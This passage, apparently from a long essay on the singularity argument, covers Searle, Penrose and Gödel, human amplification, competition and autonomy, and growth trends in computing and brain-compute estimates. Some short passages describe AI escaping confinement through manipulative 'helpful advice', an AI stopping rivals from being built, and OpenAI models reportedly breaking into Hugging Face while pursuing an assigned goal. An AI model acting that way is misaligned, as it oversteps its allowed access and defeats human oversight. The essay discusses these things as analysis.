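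One reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole room, with its rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that a story was about a man and a hamburger. His opponents can say that the memorised system understands the story even though he doesn't, but Searle thought this assumed what they had to prove.

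Even if the Chinese room argument succeeds, it cannot show that machines will fall short of people in what they do, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Chalmers therefore sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. A machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) described humans as biological machines that think and allowed that silicon chips might think too, but he denied that a program alone would be enough.

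In 2014 Searle used the same reasoning to dismiss the danger. He wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so we need not worry that they will rise up and kill us. He argued that a machine could not really be malicious without being conscious. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) replied that the danger lies in what the machine does, and pointed to Google's great efforts to design safety into its self-driving cars. Hibbard is right, and his reply also applies to premise 4, because a machine that nobody can redirect is a problem even if it has no autonomy in Searle's sense.

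#### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose, a British mathematical physicist, raised an objection that does concern behaviour. He developed an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas had published in 1961, based on Kurt Gödel's theorem about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G(F), that is true but unprovable in F. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that G(F) is true. He concluded that no formal system captures everything they can do, and that no computer program does either, because any program that produces theorems corresponds to a formal system.

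The weak point is the claim that mathematicians can see that G(F) is true. Within F, they can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. To conclude that G(F) is true, they must also know that F is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, pointed out that a system describing human reasoning might be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspecting it whether it would ever produce a contradiction. A mathematician could therefore be a computer that cannot verify that its own program is consistent.

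Penrose had a subtler argument that avoids this difficulty. Suppose a mathematician assumes that F captures her reasoning. She trusts her reasoning, so she concludes that F is sound, and that F′ is sound too, where F′ is F plus the assumption that F captures her reasoning. She can therefore see that G(F′) is true. But under that assumption her reasoning is equivalent to F′, and G(F′) can't be proved in F′, so the assumption must be false.

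Chalmers replied that the contradiction comes from the reasoner's certainty that she is consistent. He showed that, under a few mild assumptions about belief, any reasoner with this certainty will contradict herself, whether or not she is a computer. Penrose (1996) answered that the contradiction disappears if her certainty covers only statements that a given computation never halts, and he said his argument needed only those statements.

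Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent using only methods available within arithmetic. He gives a procedure that takes any derivation and proves that it does not end in a contradiction, and he proves that the procedure always works. Gödel's theorem still stands, because the single sentence usually taken to express consistency remains unprovable in arithmetic. Artemov regards that sentence as a stronger claim than consistency itself, and concludes that his result dismantles the argument of Lucas and Penrose. The result does damage the popular version of that argument, which holds that people can establish the consistency of arithmetic but a machine limited to arithmetic cannot. Penrose could still reply that people see that the unprovable sentence is true.

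The Riemann proof raises a more practical difficulty for Penrose. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. If human insight has an ingredient that no computer can reproduce, Claude managed without it on the most famous open problem in mathematics. This doesn't refute Penrose, who was writing about what an idealised mathematician could prove in principle.

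Penrose thinks the brain gets its special powers from quantum processes that no computer can simulate. Chalmers also replies that, even if Penrose is right, engineers could build machines that use the same processes, since premise 1 does not require the machine to be a computer. The remaining objection is that the mind depends on something non-physical that nobody could emulate or build. Chalmers found little evidence for this, though he has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical. Premise 1 looks like the safest of the five.

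### From extension to replacement

Proponents describe technology as an extension of human intelligence but also predict that it will surpass human intelligence. These ideas are hard to reconcile, because if technology is part of human intelligence, it cannot surpass the whole.

Chalmers avoids this problem by fixing the human baseline at the standards of his own day. He also counts people with brain implants or other technological extensions as partly artificial, so an intelligent enough combination of person and machine qualifies as AI+. This gives the claim a clear meaning but also makes it easier to satisfy, since a research team with good enough software could count as the superhuman intelligence without anyone being replaced.

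Vinge thought combining people with computers was probably the easier way to exceed human intelligence. He wrote in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, to see whether they could beat either alone. The internet was progressing fastest of all such combinations, and Vinge thought it might bring about the singularity before anything else.

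The economist Robin Hanson went further and argued that societies are already becoming more intelligent, through rising IQ scores and cultural development, and would eventually reach AI++ without any special event. Chalmers replied that this would take too long. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, a rate that would add 90 points in 300 years. That would be a remarkable change, but much smaller than the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a person. He doubted that culture could close that gap within centuries either.

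One way to decide when a tool has stopped being part of its user's intelligence is to see how it performs without the user. An accountant's calculator produces nothing without the accountant. Suppose a chess program wins 80 games out of 100 by itself and 90 when a grandmaster chooses among its suggestions. The grandmaster improves the results, so the pair is an amplified human of the kind Vinge had in mind. A few years later, an improved program wins 98 games by itself but only 95 with the grandmaster in the same role, because he sometimes overrules it when it is right.

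It also matters whether the user can follow what the tool does and correct its mistakes. The Riemann proof is a mixed case. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts of the argument, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". His choice of approach contributed to the result, so he did not get in the way as the grandmaster did. But he could not have corrected Claude's part by himself, and relied on the software Lean to check it. People also had to confirm that the code correctly stated the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement it is given.

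Chalmers expected amplified humans to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion. Biological processing is slow, and brain structure may limit what a person can take in, so designers would eventually drop the biological core or build something entirely new. If he is right, the technology that first extends human thinking would then replace it one task at a time.

That would replace human skill, which is different from replacing human purposes. Searle wrote that "our tools are extensions of our purposes", and this can remain true of a tool even when nobody understands how it works. A grandmaster who no longer improves his program's moves, for example, still decides which tournaments it enters.

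### From intelligence to autonomy

The step from superior skill to self-direction requires a further premise, that people will hand over control or that competition will force them to. Chalmers considered an alternative system that answers questions or carries out set tasks and has no goals of its own. He thought it might be a useful first step but doubted that the arrangement would last, because he expected someone would eventually build AIs with minds like ours, if only by copying brains.

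Vinge argued that competition would make restraint useless. Even if every government understood the threat and deeply feared it, he wrote, progress would continue. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought competition would also defeat safety rules built into the machine. Rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than unrestricted versions, and competition would favour those more dangerous versions.

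He thought confinement was no better. He asked readers to imagine being shut in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

Others have reasoned similarly. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Hibbard suggested that people may use superintelligent machines as tools in their rivalries and will be too caught up in the competition to take care. These expectations alone can produce a race, because each side only has to believe that the other is racing.

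But societies do restrain technologies, including some with military uses. Most countries have renounced biological weapons under a treaty that took effect in 1975. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and many governments ban human cloning. A Chinese court sent the scientist He Jiankui to prison after he announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls.

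Vinge's defenders can reply that these were easier cases. Industry found substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and no country would get rich by cloning people. Biological weapons might have offered a real advantage, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing the treaty that banned them. AI is harder to restrain than any of these because it is profitable at every stage and each improvement looks much like the last.

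This makes restraint difficult, but it doesn't justify Vinge's certainty. A country may want to build such machines first without being able to, and even a ban that only delayed the leaders by thirty years would make the "soon" in premise 3 false. Chalmers's judgement seems more accurate. He thinks people may well try to prevent such machines, though they might not succeed indefinitely.

Another gap in the argument from competition is that it explains why people would delegate more and more tasks to machines, but not why machines would end up choosing the goals. Competition rewards machines that do what their owners want. A bank that lets software trade without human approval may beat a slower bank, but no bank profits from software that has aims of its own. People could still lose control of machines if they came to depend on them too heavily to take the tasks back. Machines could also pursue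 an assigned goal by means that nobody had authorised, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Autonomy could even stop the improvement. Chalmers noted that an AI+ might decline to build a successor, because its designers had made it that way or because it realised that a more intelligent machine was not in its interests. The two halves of premise 4 would then conflict, since a machine free to choose its own direction might choose to remain the most intelligent one and use its abilities to stop anyone from building a better one.

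### Which premises depend on evidence

Philosophy and logic can provide most of the case for premise 1, although a discovery about the brain could still overturn it. Premise 5, and the part of premise 4 about direction, depend on what people, companies and governments decide to do. Past trends don't predict those decisions well, because people who dislike a forecast can act to make it false.

The rest of the argument is empirical. Whether machines can speed up their own improvement depends on what happens when AI does AI research, and on whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about rates of progress and how far machines still have to go, so they depend on measurements of computers, brains and the performance of AI systems. Chalmers thought it was a mistake to predict dates from hardware trends, as Vinge did. In his view, the main bottleneck was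 software, and in 2010 nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

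## The growth of computing power as evidence

Most predicted dates for the singularity are based on hardware trends, though Chalmers distrusted such predictions. The amount of computing that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for about a century, while a human brain does a limited amount of computing. The argument is that if the growth continues, a chart can show the year when cheap machines will match a brain, and a few decades later they will be far ahead.

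Kurzweil accepted that fast hardware is necessary for machine intelligence but not sufficient. He expected engineers to get the software largely by scanning human brains and copying their design, and he thought scanners would improve exponentially too. He still based his predicted dates mainly on hardware. Using his own estimate of the brain's computing power, he predicted that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains combined around 2049.

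### A century of calculations per dollar

Moravec charted the growth of computing power in 1988, and Kurzweil continued the work with more machines. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. He described the results in a summary of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, which J. R. Molloy (2001) copied to a mailing list. In *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil lists the five kinds of machine as electromechanical calculators and computers built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, the only kind that Moore's law covers.

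Kurzweil's points curved upwards on a logarithmic chart, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The one-year figure fits with Moore's law because smaller transistors also switched faster. After two years, a chip had twice as many transistors, each running twice as fast, so it did four times as much.

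The formula he fitted to the data simplifies to this, where C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y:

C(y) = 10^(6 · 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900, $1,000 bought enough computing power for one calculation every 28 hours, and in 2000 it bought enough for 2.5 billion calculations a second. Kurzweil called this a "double" exponential, because the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

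He explained the curve by his law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of tools to build the next, so better computers help engineers to design better computers. As computing becomes more useful, people also spend more on it, which speeds up the process again. His model comes down to two equations:

V = a · W

dW/dt = b · N · V

One model of growth in computing relates computing power per dollar to knowledge of how to build computers and spending on computing. If spending stays level, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so its growth is exponential. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate also rises, making the growth double exponential.

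The model's exponential growth depends on its first equation, in which computing power (V) rises in proportion to knowledge (W). Kurzweil thought this was cautious, because separate inventions multiply one another's effects. But if ideas get harder to use and V rises only with the square root of W, computing power grows linearly with constant spending. The model therefore explains exponential growth only by assuming that knowledge has no diminishing returns.

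Kurzweil argued that each computing technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but that the series as a whole improves exponentially. As one technology nears its limit, the pressure to find a replacement increases, and the replacement begins a new S-curve. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and then transistors took over. In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to become the sixth technology in the series.

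Jaron Lanier, an American computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer, was unconvinced. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he asked whether such trends are predictive models or whether people are connecting arbitrarily chosen data points. Kurzweil answered that the trend becomes clearer as he adds more machines, and asked whether Lanier could imagine a device from 1901 with better price-performance than one from 2001. That is a good answer to the charge of picking convenient machines, but it is weak evidence about the future, since newer machines would also have better price-performance than older ones on an S-curve that was about to flatten.

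### Smart's efficiency thesis

Smart went further than Kurzweil. According to notes on his 2003 talk, he held that everything has limits except computation, because it keeps using less space, time, energy and matter. He later named this "STEM compression", after their initials. 33rd Square's *John Smart Talks Digital Twins, AI and STEM Compression* (2013) describes it as a pattern in the history of the universe. The most complex systems were first galaxies, then stars, habitable planets, living things and now technology, and each used less of these resources than the last to create the next level of complexity.

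If Smart is right, computing avoids the resource shortage that usually makes growth level off into an S-curve. Rabbits stop multiplying when they run out of grass, but a species whose members needed half as much grass in each generation could keep growing in the same field.

Total energy use can rise even while each operation uses less energy. If each calculation takes half the energy but people do five times as many, total use rises two and a half times. Something like this has happened in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes.

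Ordinary computers also face a physical limit on efficiency. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat. Today's chips are far above this minimum, and a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it, so the limit still leaves room for much more growth. But Smart's thesis only gives a reason to expect the limit to come late. Kurzweil himself thought the capacity of matter and energy to hold intelligence would become an issue within a couple of centuries.

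### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist and futurist, thinks the limit will come much sooner. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that natural growth under competition follows a logistic curve, because its speed depends on both how much growth has already happened and how much room remains. He applies this to animal populations, epidemics, rumours and sales of new products.

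Kurzweil and Modis agree that individual technologies follow S-curves, but they disagree about what happens over a series of technologies. Modis thinks that successive S-curves fit inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) adds that periods of slow growth separate one S-curve from the next, so a new technology doesn't continue at the old one's fastest rate.

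Kurzweil and Modis can therefore draw opposite conclusions when new technologies replace old ones ever more quickly. Kurzweil sees acceleration. In Modis's model, the small S-curves are longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter towards both ends, so quicker replacement can mean that the whole process is nearly finished. He imagines a worker on a computer manufacturer's loading dock who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as before. Modis would conclude that the technology inside is about 87 percent exhausted.

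Kurzweil also accepts that the series as a whole will eventually level off. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't share his optimism, grants in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil knows every exponential is really an S-curve or something like it. The dispute is about when growth will slow. Kurzweil expects this after the singularity, while Modis expected it in the first half of this century. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on beliefs like these about how technology develops over the long run than on technical knowledge.

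#### Why early data cannot settle it

Past growth is a poor guide to where the curve bends, and Modis's own arithmetic shows why. When a quantity has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential on which it started is higher than the quantity by a fraction p/(1 − p). The gap is only 11 percent at a tenth of the ceiling, 15 percent at 13 percent of the ceiling, where Modis thinks most people would see the difference, and 100 percent at the halfway point.

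If a quantity doubled every two years in its early history and stands at 100 today, its past is consistent with four different futures.

| Ceiling | Gap between the early exponential and today's value | Value in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 991 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,118 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 50,618 |
| None | 0% | 102,400 |

The forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred, but telling them apart today would require measuring computing power to within a few percent, and nobody can measure it that precisely. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* compares the AI chips that companies bought at the end of 2025. Google's TPU v6e delivered nearly six times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's H100, partly because Google pays only what its own chips cost to make. Data this scattered are consistent with all four forecasts.

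Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, looked for a limit to growth in another way. Kurzweil had described a "knee" in exponential curves, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis pointed out that an exponential has no such point, because it always grows by the same percentage and the apparent knee moves with the vertical scale. But Kurzweil's argument hardly needs a mathematical knee. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are merely large enough to make it hard to see past.

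But Modis then used the knee himself, taking it to mean the moment when observers first notice an explosion. He looked for that moment in world population, American oil production and Moore's law, and found it at between 3 and 28 percent of the ceiling. From this he inferred that computing could grow less than a hundredfold beyond whatever level it reached at the singularity, and that supercomputers would never exceed 10^25 operations per second, whereas Kurzweil had forecast 10^50 and beyond. Modis's limit rests on only three cases and on a starting point he had just called subjective. For Moore's law, he had also assumed the ceiling he was trying to find.

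#### The internet forecast

Modis's record shows that forecasts based on S-curves can be as wrong as those based on exponentials. In a 2005 article he forecast that the number of internet users would not grow much in the near future. In 2012 he repeated that use in the United States had reached its ceiling, at 72 percent of the population. He expected that use in the European Union would not go much above 67 percent, and that use elsewhere would rise from 18 to 33 percent in ten years.

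By 2024 more than nine in ten American adults and about two-thirds of the world's people were online. Smartphones had given internet access to many people who had never owned a computer. Modis had thought that internet use in the West was already saturated, though he allowed for further growth in poorer countries once they had built the infrastructure. He had measured the limit of one way of getting online and taken it for the limit of the internet, the mistake Kurzweil warns against.

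He has had successes too. Using data up to 1988, he forecast that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of American deaths, when some other forecasts were catastrophic. The share did level off near that figure in the mid-1990s, before better drugs reduced it.

The same method can give very different ceilings for one quantity. When Modis fitted an S-curve to world population in the twentieth century, he got a ceiling of 9 billion people. When he used data going back to the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1,750 billion in about 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent either way. He reconciled the two by suggesting that more S-curves might follow the present one. That is possible, but a theory that can add another S-curve whenever growth continues makes few predictions about when growth will stop. Modis has kept to his view, most recently in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and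 Change—An Update*, which revisits his forecasts after twenty years.

### Fixing on whatever is growing fastest

In a 1998 exchange over Vinge's paper, one futurist doubted that computing deserved its special status. Observers had first worried about population, which for a while grew along a hyperbolic curve. When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed too, they turned to the expansion into space and then to computer memory and speed. The futurist argued that people naturally pay most attention to whatever is growing fastest, and that growth is fastest shortly before it begins to slow. While the excitement lasts, people see all of history as preparation for that growth.

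Fisher and Severini describe an older example of this pattern. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and turned this into a "law of acceleration" for technology in general. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

This is a good reason to distrust the choice of computing power as the quantity to measure, but a weaker reason to expect its growth to slow soon. Writers on the singularity have tracked computing power since at least the 1980s, and it has grown enormously in the roughly forty years since, so their interest in it did not mean that it was about to peak.

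Computing also differs from coal in that faster computers help people design faster computers, whereas an economy can burn more coal without anyone finding a better way to mine it. This feedback is the part of Kurzweil's argument that Adams lacked, though its existence doesn't establish how strong it is.

### Computing power up to 2026

Moore's law has slowed since Kurzweil drew his chart, though it has not stopped. According to Nvidia's specifications, its P100 chip of 2016 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon, and its H100 of 2022 has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres. That is nearly four times the density in six years, or a doubling about every three years. Clock speed, one of the two improvements behind Kurzweil's one-year doubling, had largely stopped rising by the mid-2000s because faster chips became too hot.

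Engineers found other ways to increase computing power. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which followed the H100, join two pieces of silicon, each with 104 billion transistors. Designers have also devoted more of each chip to the arithmetic that AI uses. Memory for AI chips is now stacked in layers, but the processors are still mostly flat, so the three-dimensional computing that Kurzweil expected has only partly arrived.

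Modis's forecast for computer chips was no more accurate than his forecast for the internet. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off, and he predicted a lull of about twenty years in which chips would improve little. A leading Intel server processor had about 3 billion transistors at the time. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion, about 30 times as many.

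The quantities that matter most for AI have grown at very different rates. The density figure below is based on the Nvidia chips already described, and the other figures come from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, 2016–2022 | 26% | 3 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
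| Cost of training leading models | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
| Computing used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

#### Price-performance

The performance figure is the closest to what Kurzweil plotted. Epoch AI calculated it by dividing the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by buyers' inflation-adjusted spending on them. Performance per dollar grew only about 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Because there are only twelve quarters of data, the true average growth rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 66 percent a year.

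A comparison over a longer period gives nearly the same result. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years, an average gain of 49 percent a year.

Kurzweil's formula implies a gain of about 770 times over those nine years, and a doubling time of less than eleven months by 2025. The actual doubling time is about twice as long. The comparison isn't exact, because Kurzweil plotted whole computers and Epoch AI uses the peak performance in chips' specifications, which real programs may not reach. Nvidia's large profit margins raise the price of computing above the cost of production, but a constant margin can't slow the growth rate. The difference is too large to be explained by details of measurement.

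Price-performance has continued to grow exponentially, much as Kurzweil expected, but the rate of growth has not kept rising. In 2006, Modis gave a reason to expect this. Kurzweil's measure divides performance by price, and Modis argued that each follows its own S-curve. The ratio of two S-curves can look like a double exponential for a time and then grow more slowly than a simple exponential.

#### Training compute

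The computing that companies use to train leading language models has grown much faster than anything on Kurzweil's chart. Epoch AI estimates that it has multiplied by four to six each year since 2020. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Across the leading models, the total has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. These are outside estimates, since companies rarely publish the figures.

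Measured in doublings, about three-quarters of this growth comes from larger budgets and the rest from better performance per dollar. If performance per dollar rises by 49 percent a year and developers spend 3.5 times as much, computing grows about 5.2 times a year, almost exactly the rate Epoch AI finds. Demand for computing has so far kept growing, although Modis expected people to lose interest in having more of it, just as they no longer demand faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. Kurzweil's model included rising expenditure as a cause of growth.

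Spending can't sustain this pace for long, however. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter now grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from about 6 in 2023. If training continues to grow fivefold a year, the share of new chips needed for the largest training run will double every year. Starting from 1 percent, it would reach 100 percent in less than seven years.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reaches a similar conclusion about the leading companies as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's supply of AI computing because they still use only part of it. They may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world can make. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production enough to maintain the trend would require dramatic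 economic changes.

If training budgets stopped growing, the computing power they buy would still increase by 49 percent a year as chips became better value. But at that rate, the next ten-thousandfold increase would take about 23 years, compared with about six for the last one.

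## Comparisons between computers and the human brain

A chart of computing power per dollar contains no date on which anything important happens. To get one, forecasters estimate how many operations a second a computer would need to do the brain's work, and look for the year when the trend reaches that number. If a machine at a given price performs C operations a second today, the target is B, and computing power doubles every d years, the wait is:

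t = d · log₂(B / C)

Suppose $1,000 buys 10^13 operations a second, the target is 10^15, and the speed that $1,000 buys doubles every two years. Reaching the target requires a hundredfold increase, which takes 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years.

The date this method predicts depends on the logarithm of the target, so a tenfold error in the target adds or removes only 3.3 doublings. In the summary that Molloy copied, Kurzweil wrote that even errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years. But plausible estimates for the brain range from about 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, a factor of ten thousand, or about 13 doublings. The date therefore varies by 20 years if computing power doubles every 18 months, and by 27 years if it doubles every two years.

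### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he had written robot vision programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, described the retina as checking about a million points for edges and movement, ten times a second. His programs needed about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina would take:

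1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gave him 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec tested this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak test, since a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

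Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is also less certain than it looks. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his first estimate, in the 1970s, was 10^12, which he got by counting switching operations in the brain. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate tenfold, to 10^14.

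Moravec was more interested in cheap computers than in supercomputers. He asked why anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of "inexpensive original-model humans" were available. In 1998 he expected suitable computers to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, and in 2004 he gave a date of about 2030. He expected intelligence to come later than the hardware, and in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that such machines would start to rival human intelligence in 2050.

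### Counting signals

Kurzweil and Bostrom multiplied the number of neurons by the number of connections each one has and by how often those connections are active. Kurzweil's sum was:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by assuming 10^11 neurons, 5,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, since large groups of neurons often fire together so that their signal can be distinguished from noise. He therefore took Moravec's 10^14 as his lower figure.

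Assuming that computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He was right about both. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 operations a second by October 2005, and by 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10^17. But in a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in artificial general intelligence in recent years. In 2008 he added that he put the chance of superintelligence arriving by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

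### Carlsmith's review

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith carried out a much fuller review for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. He measured computing power in floating-point operations, which are additions, multiplications and other arithmetic on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation.

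Carlsmith asked how many operations a second would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, which could be more than the minimum needed. He thought it was confused to ask for the brain's "equivalent" in computer operations. A steel bridge has no equivalent number of bricks, but an engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge across the same river.

Carlsmith preferred to model the signals that cells send one another. Neurons fire much less often than Kurzweil and Bostrom had assumed, perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. With 10^14 to 10^15 connections, that makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 operations for each signal, giving 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He expected learning to fit within that range. He expected chemical signals and other processes to add little, because they are slower, rarer or less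 precise.

Carlsmith then updated Moravec's method of scaling up from one part of the brain. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina performs tasks such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Artificial neural networks that predict its output need 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling up from these networks would imply 10^16 to 10^20 operations a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith gave these numbers little weight because the networks may use much more computation than necessary.

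Estimates based on image recognition were lower. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories at ten images a second, roughly the human pace, uses about 10^10 operations a second. Carlsmith's middle case assumed that fully human performance would take a hundred times as much computation and that the task would occupy 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain, guesses of a kind he called "very made-up". Together they imply a total of 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second for the whole brain.

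A third approach used physics to estimate an upper limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum for the heat released by erasing a bit, so an ideal conventional computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 operations a second. This is not a strict limit for the brain, which may not work by anything like those operations. Carlsmith also mentioned attempts to infer computing power from how fast the brain moves information. One suggested 10^14 or less, and another 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

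He concluded that 10^15 operations a second were more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that there was a less than 10 percent chance that the task needs more than 10^21.

These estimates lead to very different dates even when the hardware trend is the same. In 2020 an Nvidia V100 chip cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 operations a second, so $1,000 bought about 10^13. If that amount grows by 49 percent a year, the recent rate for AI chips, the dates are:

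| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Year when $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Carlsmith's main range | 10^13 | 2020 |
| Moravec | 10^14 | 2026 |
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10^15 | 2032 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 2039 |
| Bostrom's upper figure and the top of Carlsmith's main range | 10^17 | 2043 |

The table overstates the machines' performance for their price, because it uses the chip's top speed and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer. It also treats Moravec's instructions as floating-point operations. Katja Grace (2015) converted his figure to about 3 × 10^13, which would make his date three years earlier. Kurzweil had predicted 2023 for his own figure. Moravec's forecast of the 2020s looks much better, mainly because his target was 200 times lower.

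*Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), by the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, estimates when hardware will match the human brain at a similar running cost. It gives a 30 percent chance that this had already happened, a 45 percent chance that it would happen between then and 2040, and a 25 percent chance that it would take longer.

### Fast insects and the complexity brake

All these dates are for hardware, and researchers have argued since the 1970s about how much hardware matters. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and joked that the field lacked the work of two Newtons and three Einsteins.

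A futurist in the 1998 exchange over Vinge's paper made a similar objection. If programmers can model a small insect today, a million times more memory and speed in forty years would only let them model many insects very quickly. Modeling anything more intelligent would require better design methods, which people would have to find at human speed unless machines could evolve them.

Moravec answered that better programs had tended to appear once researchers had faster machines. A robot could follow a white line with a computer running at one million instructions per second, and a road with one running at a hundred million. The methods also changed. Early software for reading printed text used rules written by hand for the parts of each letter, whereas programs on faster computers could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

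The best-known case against relying on hardware is *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045, the year Kurzweil had given for the singularity.

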